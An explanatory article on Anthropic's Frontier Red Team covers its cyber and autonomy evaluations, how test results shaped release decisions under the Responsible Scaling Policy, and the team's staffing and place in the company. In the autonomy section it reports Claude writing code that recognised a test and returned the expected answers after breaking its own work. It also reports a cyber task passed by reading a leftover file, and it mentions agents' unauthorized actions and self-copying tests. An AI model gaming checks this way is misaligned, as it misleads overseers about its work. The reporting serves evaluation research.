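The large networks came from the team's work with Carnegie Mellon University, whose toolkit, Incalmo, changed the result. The model decides what to do next, such as searching a machine for passwords, and Incalmo carries it out using low-level commands. With the toolkit, Claude reached all its objectives in two of the three large networks, one of which had 48 machines. When it failed, it tended to stop after finding only part of the data.

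Incalmo did not yet work outside these simulations, so Anthropic treated the result as a sign of things to come rather than an immediate danger. In March 2025, it predicted that models would get better at planning and might soon make such toolkits obsolete. That July, after tests with Pattern Labs, the team reported especially notable improvement in Claude Opus 4.

Scores can also be misleadingly high. In one challenge, the model was supposed to break into a vulnerable server and retrieve a hidden code. It failed to break in, but it searched the computer it was running on and found the code in a file the testers had left there. A program that checked only the code would have recorded a successful attack. The team caught the mistake because its members read some of the transcripts, which record each step a model takes during a test.

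By April 2026 Cybench was saturated too. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's version. It was also the first model to complete a private simulation of an attack on a company's network from start to finish, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. A year earlier, Claude had failed at much smaller networks.

Anthropic has since turned to tests closer to real software. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 lists four: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a test based on version 147 of the Firefox browser, and one that uses OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for finding bugs in open-source programs. These tests still separate models to some extent. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 showed the new model matching or beating Mythos 5.1 on all the tests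 reported. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

### Autonomy

The autonomy tests check whether a model could speed up AI research so much that Anthropic would struggle to keep track of the risks. In early 2025 Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or otherwise dramatically speed up the development of new models. The company could rule this out by showing that Claude could not do a wide range of software tasks that would take a junior engineer two to eight hours.

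One test drew on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports from software projects. The model had to change the code so it passed automatic checks. The team kept the 42 problems that would take a person more than an hour and set the threshold at half of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 9.65 of them on average, or 23 per cent.

Another test asked the model to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Its score, called F1, combines precision (P), the share of the entries it keeps that belong there, with recall (R), the share of the right entries that it keeps:

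F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that returns the whole file unchanged scores about 67 per cent if half the entries are unwanted, because recall is then 1 and precision is 0.5. Claude's median score was only slightly higher, at 70.2 per cent. But it scored above 80 per cent, which Anthropic counted as success, in 4 of its 30 attempts. The threshold was a success rate of 20 per cent, so two more successes would have reached it. The model therefore seemed close to the threshold by its success rate, even though its median score suggested it was nowhere near a solution.

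The team also directly tested Claude's ability to do machine-learning research. It used four problems from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from the non-profit METR. Claude averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the solution it starts with and 1 is an expert's solution. Anthropic's own suite had seven problems, such as making the code that trains a small model run faster.

In one of these, an expert had made the code about four times as fast. Claude made it seven times as fast, then kept changing it and broke some of the calculations. It then wrote code that recognised the test and supplied the expected answers, rather than going back to the working version. The final program passed the checks but ran more slowly than the version Claude had abandoned. The checks alone would not have revealed the sevenfold speedup or the cheating.

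#### After the tests saturated

These tests lost most of their value within about a year. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives scores on SWE-bench Verified of 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 93.9 per cent for Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. These scores can't be compared with the 23 per cent above, which was for the hard problems only. One commenter had devised a way to convert such scores into the length of task a model could complete half the time, and the new score implied a rise from 6 hours to more than 34. The commenter didn't trust this result, because near the top of a scale a few percentage points can reflect almost any difference in ability.

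Outside testers had trouble too. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But it saw the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August, when the company published its second risk report. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though the commentary found the company noticeably less sure.

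The company has since focused more on the pace of its own research. Its September card for Mythos 5.1 includes measures of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic and lists the ways the model falls short of human researchers. Later that month, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff, and that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

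METR has changed its methods as well. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested how well the model reasoned about conceptual arguments. Conceptual reasoning is much harder to score than the contest, which has a clear winner. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

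The most recent estimate of the pace of AI research inside Anthropic is higher than the company's September statement might suggest. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. At 1.9 times, a year's progress takes a little over six months. METR's estimate is for October, after the release of Opus 5.5, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

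An outsider can't easily repeat that estimate because it depends on the company's internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

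## How do its results affect the release of a model?

The frontier red team makes recommendations, and Anthropic's leaders decide. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2024 and 2025, the final say on how the company could release a model belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure that Anthropic carries out the policy. The team influenced them considerably through the evidence it supplied, because the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was safe to release with ordinary protections.

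### From a score to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure, whose main features date from October 2024. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through full testing. If so, the new model needed full testing too. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which means that it performed as well as the old model would have with four times the computing power in training. It also met the standard if it had six months' worth of improvements in elicitation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic measured these improvements by the time elapsed because it had no better method. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full test of any model.

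At the end of full testing, Anthropic had to make the case that it had mapped the most likely routes to catastrophe and that the model lacked the skills they required. It also had to show that a realistic attacker couldn't draw out those skills, even with a stolen copy of the model and no safeguards. Finally, it had to estimate whether further training or better elicitation would change the results before the next round of testing. The company aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

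The argument went into a Capability Report, which also recommended what to do about release. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the frontier red team wrote the report, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. The report and the review went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If those two decided to go ahead, the policy required them to share their decision and the papers behind it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board, before the release, but it didn't require either body's consent.

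If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It had to move up to ASL-3 protections and then check that the model didn't need ASL-4. The team's findings could therefore change the terms of a model's release without proving that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic could still release a model that crossed a threshold once it had the required protections. If those protections weren't ready, the two executives could approve temporary substitutes, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for dangerous subjects. The company had to withdraw a model only if no substitute was adequate. If the problem was the risk of theft, it had to delete the weights. It expected such steps to be rare. It also promised to pause the training of equally or more capable models until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

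### October 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the team had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for nearly two weeks in October and recommended ASL-2, the baseline protections that all Claude models had at the time. Anthropic released the model with those protections. The recommendation suited the company's commercial interests, so it is hard to tell from this case whether the executives would have accepted less welcome advice.

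Two weeks is also a short time for such work, and Anthropic already knew that rushing could make it worse. In a review dated 15 October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways its most recent tests had fallen short of its own policy. It isn't clear whether these were the tests of the upgraded Sonnet or an earlier round. The company had finished them three days after its three-month deadline and said the extra time had improved the elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the company had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin its policy required, so it relied on rough predictions.

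Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work, and began systematically tracking gaps in elicitation. The new version of the policy also no longer required particular tests named in advance, and called instead for the kind of argument described above. The team could then replace an outdated test without waiting for a policy change. The new version also left more to the judgement of the people who wrote and approved the report.

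### February 2025: ten days' delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic held up the release of the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for ten days after a controlled trial indicated that it could help terrorists make biological weapons. TIME's March 2026 cover article by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo describes the episode, and Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room* retells it. Five members of the team received the results in February 2025 while at a conference in Santa Clara, California. They hurried back to their hotel room and spent hours going through the data, but they still weren't sure whether the model was safe.

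The ranges Anthropic later published with its results help explain their doubts. The uplift was about 2.1 times, below the company's limit of 2.8, but the average scores of the two groups using Claude had ranges of ±21 and ±20 percentage points. If those ranges express uncertainty about the averages, scores at the top of the ranges would mean an uplift of roughly 3 times, just over the limit, even if the scores of people without Claude stayed the same.

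The ten-day delay comes from TIME's reporting. Anthropic's own account of the release decision doesn't mention a delay, but it describes extra rounds of review, which is consistent with TIME's account. Normally the red team wrote one report and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote one critique. This time the first results showed "complex patterns", and the teams exchanged several rounds of criticism and revision before the final report went to the executives. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

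The executives settled on ASL-2, although Anthropic had run its trials with people on earlier snapshots and not on the version it released. For the released version, it checked that scores on automated tests fell within the range of the snapshot used in those trials. This was a reasonable shortcut, since repeating the trials would have taken much longer, but it assumed that two versions with similar automated scores would be about equally helpful to a person.

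Anthropic declared the model "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, and in the same document saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The two statements are compatible because the test under the policy was whether better use of the existing model might take it over a threshold before the next round of tests, and a newly trained model would get its own assessment. Still, the margin can't have been very wide if the company thought its next model might need those safeguards.

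Although the release went ahead, the doubts led Anthropic to speed up its work on classifiers and monitoring for the new model and to continue its preparations for ASL-3. The episode is the clearest evidence that the team could delay a product, which it did on the basis of an ambiguous result.

### May 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared the stricter standard because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to need it. According to Goldman, the red team's assessments led Anthropic to apply the standard to Claude Opus 4.

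The results did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3, but had ruled out the need for anything stricter. It said that acting early meant it could develop and test the protections before it needed them. It would keep studying the model, and might relax or remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

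Anthropic presented applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a choice, since its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But according to the same announcement, ASL-3 is compulsory for any model that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had made that finding for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did not announce one for Opus 4. Without such a finding, its own rules required ASL-3. The word "precautionary" fits the evidence, but it makes the decision sound more voluntary than it probably was.

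The distinction caused confusion outside the company. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier promise. One commenter agreed that the promise had changed but wondered whether the company had technically broken it, since Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without saying that it had reached that level. Safeguards applied as a precaution protect the public as well as those applied after a confirmed finding, but without that finding it is harder to tell which of the company's other obligations have taken effect.

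Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. On 14 May 2025, in the month of the release, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, and guarding against a determined employee with access to the weights is difficult. But the timing shows a limit on the team's influence, because the company's leaders decide what a higher standard contains, even though a test result can trigger it.

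### Has the team ever stopped a release?

No public account describes a model that Anthropic cancelled because of the team's findings. But the company tests early versions of its models during training, so it could have abandoned or retrained a worrying one before outsiders knew it existed. In the known cases, the team's work affected when a model was released or the protections that came with it.

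Anthropic came closest to stopping a release in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. According to *Anthropic Might Be the Most Powerful Company in the World*, the company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly and said it had found serious vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and web browser". Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The suspicion is fair, since describing a model as too dangerous to release can also promote it, but the model's results on hacking tests give the company's concern some support.

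Hacking is one of the red team's main subjects, so its findings probably contributed to the decision, but the policy had no hacking threshold for them to trigger. In 2025 Anthropic had listed advanced cyber operations only as an ability to watch, and had mentioned gradual releases and different levels of access as possible responses. The policy in force by April 2026 had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic's leaders therefore imposed the strictest known limit on the release of a Claude model at their own discretion. By September the public could use a later version, called Fable, with tighter safeguards.

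On 1 September, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported another pause that year. The company was pausing some training and evaluations because of the conduct of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The pause didn't apply to the release of a finished model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

Besides using thresholds to govern its own releases, Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act by showing them evidence that a model had crossed one. When it announced the rewritten policy in February 2026, it said that this had largely failed because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

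It gave biology as its example. Claude now passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

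The same difficulty had arisen with AI research. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that the model wouldn't pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said this was increasingly hard to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it judged that the policy didn't yet require one.

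Anthropic gave up the old system only partly because test results were ambiguous. The system already had a rule for ambiguous results, which was to treat a doubtful model as dangerous, and the rule had worked for Opus 4. Anthropic complained that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for action by anyone else. The next level, ASL-4, was a more pressing problem. Anthropic had never fully defined it, and thought that protections against the most capable states might be impossible for one company to build. Under the old rule, an uncertain test result might have obliged it to provide protections that it didn't know how to provide. It could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

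### What changed in the link between tests and releases

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the Capability Report with a Risk Report, which covers a group of models at once. The new report also addresses the protections in place and whether the models' benefits justify the remaining risk.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic writes its main assessment | When a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested | Every three to six months, for all its public models and some internal ones |
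| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| What the board and the Trust do | They learn of the decision before a release goes ahead | They learn of it after the two executives approve the report, but must give their own approval if the case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose |
| What happens if a model may have crossed a threshold | Anthropic acts as though it has | Anthropic assesses the risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |
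| When Anthropic must delay | When it lacks both the required protections and an adequate substitute | In two situations that depend on its competitors |

Risk Reports don't accompany each release. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publicly explain, usually in the system card, how the new model changes the report's analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer still receives the test results and can refuse to approve a release. But a bad result no longer leads automatically to a particular set of protections.

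The difference is clearest for new kinds of biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a model able to give substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons programme would need ASL-4. Under version 3.0, it planned to respond to the nearest equivalent threshold by applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advising governments on detecting such threats. It recommended that the whole industry adopt a higher standard, strong enough to resist well-funded and well-staffed attackers, but didn't promise to meet that standard alone. In June, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold.

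The remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models. In AI research, a model meets that threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic must delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can resume if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong argument that the risk is contained and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both duties depend on other companies' models and safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either duty applies.

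Readers soon found gaps in the wording. In version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the research threshold refers to a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Productivity could double well before progress does, because progress also depends on things such as computing power. Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it. That freedom is useful, but the red team can't invoke it as it could once invoke a rule.

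Critics have objected to the loss of firm commitments and the vagueness of what replaced them. GovAI drew attention to the original promise to pause if protections weren't ready. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including if its competitors made no similar promises, so the rewrite didn't break the policy's rules on revision. The complaint about vagueness, which Mowshowitz made about Claude Mythos 5.2, is harder to answer. If the company doesn't say in advance what evidence would change its mind, outsiders can't easily tell whether its judgement is careful or just convenient.

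Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer independent bodies to judge such arguments for the whole industry. At the end of April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

### Who runs the evaluations now?

Anthropic's published documents do not make clear which team now runs the evaluations under the policy. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's "internal subject matter experts" carry out the assessment and draft the Risk Report, and "separate internal reviewers" critique it. The 2025 rules didn't assign the Capability Report to a named team either. The evidence that the red team wrote it comes from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card.

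There is some evidence that the team still tests for hacking. In July 2026, on the team's pages, Anthropic described the tests in which Claude had reached real systems as "our cybersecurity evaluations", which it ran with an outside partner. But "our" could mean the company rather than the team. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, as it stood in November, Anthropic described the team's work as stress-testing AI systems to understand their current capabilities and anticipate what comes next. That description would cover the evaluations under the policy, but Anthropic doesn't mention them in the team's mission statement.

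The team probably still contributes evidence, at least on hacking. It is unknown whether the team still writes the central assessment, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

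## Who works on the team, and whom does it report to?

Logan Graham worked in machine-learning research and government before he joined Anthropic. According to the CV he filed with Congress in December 2025, he earned an economics degree at the University of British Columbia and went to Oxford in 2015 as a Rhodes Scholar. He finished a doctorate in engineering science there in 2020. His thesis was on causality and interpretability (why a system gives the answers it does) in machine learning.

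While still a student, he worked at X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, where he was the first person hired for a project that applied machine learning to biology. He wrote software to analyse genetic data, then hired and led three researchers. In 2019 he spent a few months at Babylon Health, a British digital health company, working on software for causal reasoning.

From July 2020 to July 2022, Graham was a special adviser to the British prime minister. He led on artificial intelligence and also covered research funding, data policy and the security of technology. He writes that he "conceived of and wrote" the UK's National AI Strategy and oversaw its Biosecurity Strategy. The evidence for his share in these is his own account, and government strategies usually have many authors. The job was good preparation for leading a team that briefs officials, because he had spent two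 years receiving such briefings.

Graham describes his current job as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". "Enhancing" is a slightly surprising word for the head of a team that looks for danger. He may mean only elicitation (drawing out abilities a model already has), or he may mean work that makes later models more capable. In the second case, the team has some stake in the abilities it measures, so its place in the company matters more.

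### The other members

The Wall Street Journal's December 2024 report named three more members, one for each of the team's main subjects. Newton Cheng worked on cybersecurity, Anjali Gopal on biology and Daniel Freeman on autonomy. Robert Heaton, an engineer who works from London, wrote the February 2025 recruiting post that describes the three sub-teams.

Keane Lucas became another public face of the team in August 2025, when he spoke at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, about Claude's results in hacking contests. Goldman describes him as a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon University. She also lists a bioengineering expert and three physicists on the team but does not name them.

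These descriptions are more than a year old, and Anthropic's page for the team doesn't list its members, so it is hard to tell who has stayed. Anthropic says its Red blog publishes research from the team "and occasionally other teams at Anthropic", so a byline there doesn't prove membership. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at the company whose work appears on the blog, may belong to the team or only collaborate with it.

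### How large is the team?

The Journal put the team at 11 people in December 2024. Goldman reported about 15 researchers in September 2025, and Graham gave the same number in his CV that December, along with "dozens of external contractors".

By then Anthropic had approximately 2,300 employees, according to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, so fifteen people were about 0.7 per cent of the company. That share is a poor measure of how much effort Anthropic puts into finding dangers, because it leaves out contractors, who might easily outnumber the staff, and outside partners such as SecureBio and Deloitte. It also leaves out employees who do related work, such as the red-teamers Kahn mentions, who look for weaknesses in Claude's protections so that the safeguards team can fix them, and the alignment researchers who criticised the red team's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

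The total of 2,300 is also an awkward denominator, because each new salesperson lowers the red team's share without weakening its work. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in late 2023, and Kahn writes that it was hiring "an army of salespeople", customer support engineers and marketing staff as well as researchers. The number of people available to test each new model would be more informative, but it would have to account for contractors' hours and the work that Claude now does.

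The latest indication of the team's size is from March 2026, when Anthropic combined it with two other research groups. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the three groups had around 30 people in total. If the red team still had 15, it made up about half of the new unit. Anthropic's job advertisements that month still called the team "small".

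### What Anthropic asks for and pays

*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* lists the team's openings in early 2025 for engineers to build the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy required, and for researchers in biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy. Some jobs were in San Francisco or Seattle, others were in London, and one was open to remote workers in the United States. Most of the team lived on the West Coast, with some on the East Coast and a couple in London. Heaton thought the testing job was ideal for generalist engineers, who would spend half their time building reliable systems and the other half on questions such as how much work a model would have to do to build a computer cluster and copy itself onto it.

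Anthropic's job listing for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, which was online in March 2026, requires deep expertise in cybersecurity, strong programming skills and experience of research with AI agents. Experience of finding flaws, winning hacking competitions or building demonstrations would help. Applicants need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but not a doctorate. They must also be comfortable with sensitive projects that require discretion, and must move to San Francisco before they start.

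The salary for that job ranges from $320,000 to $850,000 a year. The range is wide because the advertisement covers both ordinary researchers and senior ones, who would also set the direction of the research. Fifteen people on those salaries would cost Anthropic between $4.8 million and $12.8 million a year, before shares and other benefits. Kahn reported in December 2025 that the company's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $10 billion, so even the higher figure is little more than 0.1 per cent of revenue. Salaries alone probably did not keep the team small. Suitable people may be scarce, or Anthropic may have preferred a small group.

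On 15 July 2026 Anthropic advertised a more senior job, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, with a salary of $485,000 to $690,000. The lead would run a new cybersecurity team that Anthropic was setting up inside the frontier red team. The new team would be "incubated with the highest priority", which suggests that it might later become independent. The lead would hire researchers, choose partners outside the company and travel at least to Washington. They would also help make decisions at the highest levels of the company, including how widely to share advanced abilities and how to safeguard the models that have them. Because the job was new, the advertisement doesn't imply that Cheng or Lucas had left.

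#### Hiring people who expect rapid progress

Graham told Goldman that he most wanted recruits to have "craftiness", more than any particular training. Dan Lahav, whose company had tested Claude 4 as an outside evaluator, thought team members had to be serious AI scientists who could also explain their results clearly.

Graham called himself "AGI-pilled", meaning that he believes AI models will just keep getting better. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) He said that team members' views varied, but that they were probably more AGI-pilled than most people. By July 2026 Anthropic had made this close to a hiring criterion, since the new cybersecurity lead was to recruit "AGI-pilled cybersecurity researchers".

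There is a good case for hiring such people. Someone who expects progress to stall has little reason to write tests for abilities that no model yet has, and the models' rapid improvement since 2023 has made the belief look sound. The risk is that people who share an expectation may be too quick to see it confirmed, especially when a result is ambiguous. Setting thresholds in advance and inviting criticism from another team reduce that risk. These measures help less with open-ended judgements, such as whether a model's research plan shows real insight, and Anthropic relies on such judgements more now than it did in 2025.

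### From policy to the Anthropic Institute

While recruiting for the team in February 2025, Heaton described it as a technical research group "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations". This arrangement suited the work because the team needed early access to models and help from the people who trained them, but also had to deal with officials.

In September 2025, Goldman reported that the team was in the policy division under Jack Clark, who had earlier led policy work at OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's other safety and security teams, which were under the company's technical leaders. The team may have moved between February and September, or Goldman may have been describing the formal line of management while Heaton was describing how the team worked from day to day.

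On 11 March 2026, Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute and gave Clark a new title, Head of Public Benefit. The Institute took in the frontier red team; the societal impacts team, which studies how people use AI; and the economic research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic also hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek to study how AI could change economic activity. It planned a small staff of analysts to draw the research together and "broadcast our work to the world".

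The Institute has a broader remit than the red team had in the policy division. The Institute's website lists four areas of research: jobs and the economy, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI research and development. The red team's work on misuse falls mainly under threats and resilience, and its work on autonomy falls mainly under AI research and development. The team now shares a leader with economists and social scientists whose subjects have little to do with national security.

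On the same day, Anthropic made Public Policy a separate organisation under Sarah Heck, who had been its head of external affairs and had once worked for the White House National Security Council. Her staff argue for the company's positions on issues such as export controls, transparency and energy. Until then, Clark had led both the researchers who produced evidence about AI's dangers and the people who lobbied governments about them. The reorganisation separated the two groups, at least formally.

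#### Conflicting descriptions in 2026

Anthropic's job advertisements still described the old structure. The one for cybersecurity researchers that was online in March 2026 placed the team "within Anthropic's Policy organization". In June, the jobs site CareerBuilder still listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team Cyber* with almost the same wording. Employers often reuse old text in advertisements, and jobs sites leave copies up for months. The March announcement is better evidence because Anthropic wrote it to explain the new structure.

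The July advertisement for a cybersecurity lead supports this reading. It lists Policy, along with Training and Safeguards, among the "other" teams the lead would work with, which would be an odd way to describe the lead's own department.

Anthropic's leadership changed again in August, when it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, as its first chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy and government relations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, dates the news to 4 August. Anthropic did not mention the Institute or the red team in its announcement. Cuéllar's responsibilities overlap with the work Heck was leading, so Heck's organisation probably came under him, but there is no sign that the red team did.

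In November Anthropic listed the red team on its website as one of seven research groups, including Alignment and Interpretability. The list covers groups that publish research and doesn't show who manages them. The team most likely still belongs to the Institute, and Clark is most likely still responsible for it. Anthropic has not named Graham's manager in any of these documents.

The Institute also gives the team's findings a second route to the top of the company. In the Institute's research agenda, Anthropic writes that it expects the Institute's work to become an increasingly important input to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped to develop the agenda. This could matter if the chief executive and the red team disagreed about a danger, since the Trust's members would already know the research. But Anthropic doesn't mention any right for the team to take its concerns to the Trust.

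### Does it matter where the team sits?

Clark told Goldman that placing the team in his policy organisation was a "very intentional decision", because the team produces evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own decisions. For example, Anthropic had been telling the White House that it expected very powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and Clark said this forecast came directly from the kinds of new tests the team was running. Some of these tests involved long, complicated cyberattacks, and Anthropic had never published those, so a model could not have learned the answers from the internet.

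This is a reasonable argument for keeping researchers close to the people who talk to governments. A forecast based on test results is more useful to officials than one based on a chief executive's enthusiasm. But officials can't check tests that are kept private, so they have to trust the company, and it is fair to ask what else the company hopes to gain.

Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, raised that question in the same article, saying that a red team's place in a company shapes its incentives. In her view, putting this one under policy signalled that catastrophic risks are political and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. It probably also gave Anthropic leverage in Washington, and it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former US defence official, saw the same commercial advantage but was less troubled by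 it. She thought companies with a reputation for safety help write the rules, and the rules determine who gets the most valuable government work.

Clark said the main purpose of the team's work was to learn about safety, though he also expected it to lead eventually to a much larger market for AI.

#### What each arrangement rewards

A red team that answers to the people who build and sell models has a motive to find nothing, because a worrying result could delay a product its managers want to release. That pressure is weaker when the team reports to a policy chief, but the team may then have a motive to seek striking results, because dramatic demonstrations get more attention from officials.

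Anthropic's recruiting shows traces of this second motive. The company wanted its cybersecurity researchers to turn findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public. The cybersecurity lead was to publish for "maximum impact" and to "shut down and avoid low-impact research or research communication". Most research managers reasonably want their work to have an impact, but a finding that a model gives an attacker no help may be important even if it has little impact. Anthropic did report one such finding, from its 2024 laboratory trial, so the motive has not kept every low-impact result from being published.

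Critics already suspected the company of exaggerating. Kahn reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Clark and Anthropic in 2025 of playing up threats to win public support for rules that suited the company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar accusation against Dario Amodei, who called it "an outrageous lie". Neither accusation was about the red team's tests, but while Clark ran both the tests and the lobbying, anyone who distrusted the lobbying had an easy reason to distrust the tests too.

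The Decoder reports that by early 2026 the US government had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic had responded by suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President. If Anthropic hoped the team would improve its relations with the government, it had little success. This doesn't refute Weedon, since Anthropic may have tried that strategy and failed, but it does make it harder to explain the team mainly as a way of pleasing the government in office.

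Creating the Institute addressed part of her objection. The red team no longer shares an organisation with the people who argue for the company's positions, so it has less reason to produce results that support any of them. It still has reason to seek attention, because Anthropic set up the Institute to tell the world what the company is learning. Clark, who leads the Institute, is a co-founder of Anthropic and remains one of its best-known advocates.

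#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Goldman found in September 2025 that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did. OpenAI's red teaming feeds into its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI has since hired a new Head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. He announced the move in early February 2026, according to the technology site VKTR. VKTR calls him a former AI safety researcher at Anthropic, which doesn't show that he worked on the red team. The appointment gives OpenAI a senior person whose title covers preparing for severe risks, whereas at Anthropic Graham leads the research and the Responsible Scaling Officer looks after the policy. Goldman's comparison is still the best available for Google DeepMind, but it is more than a year old.

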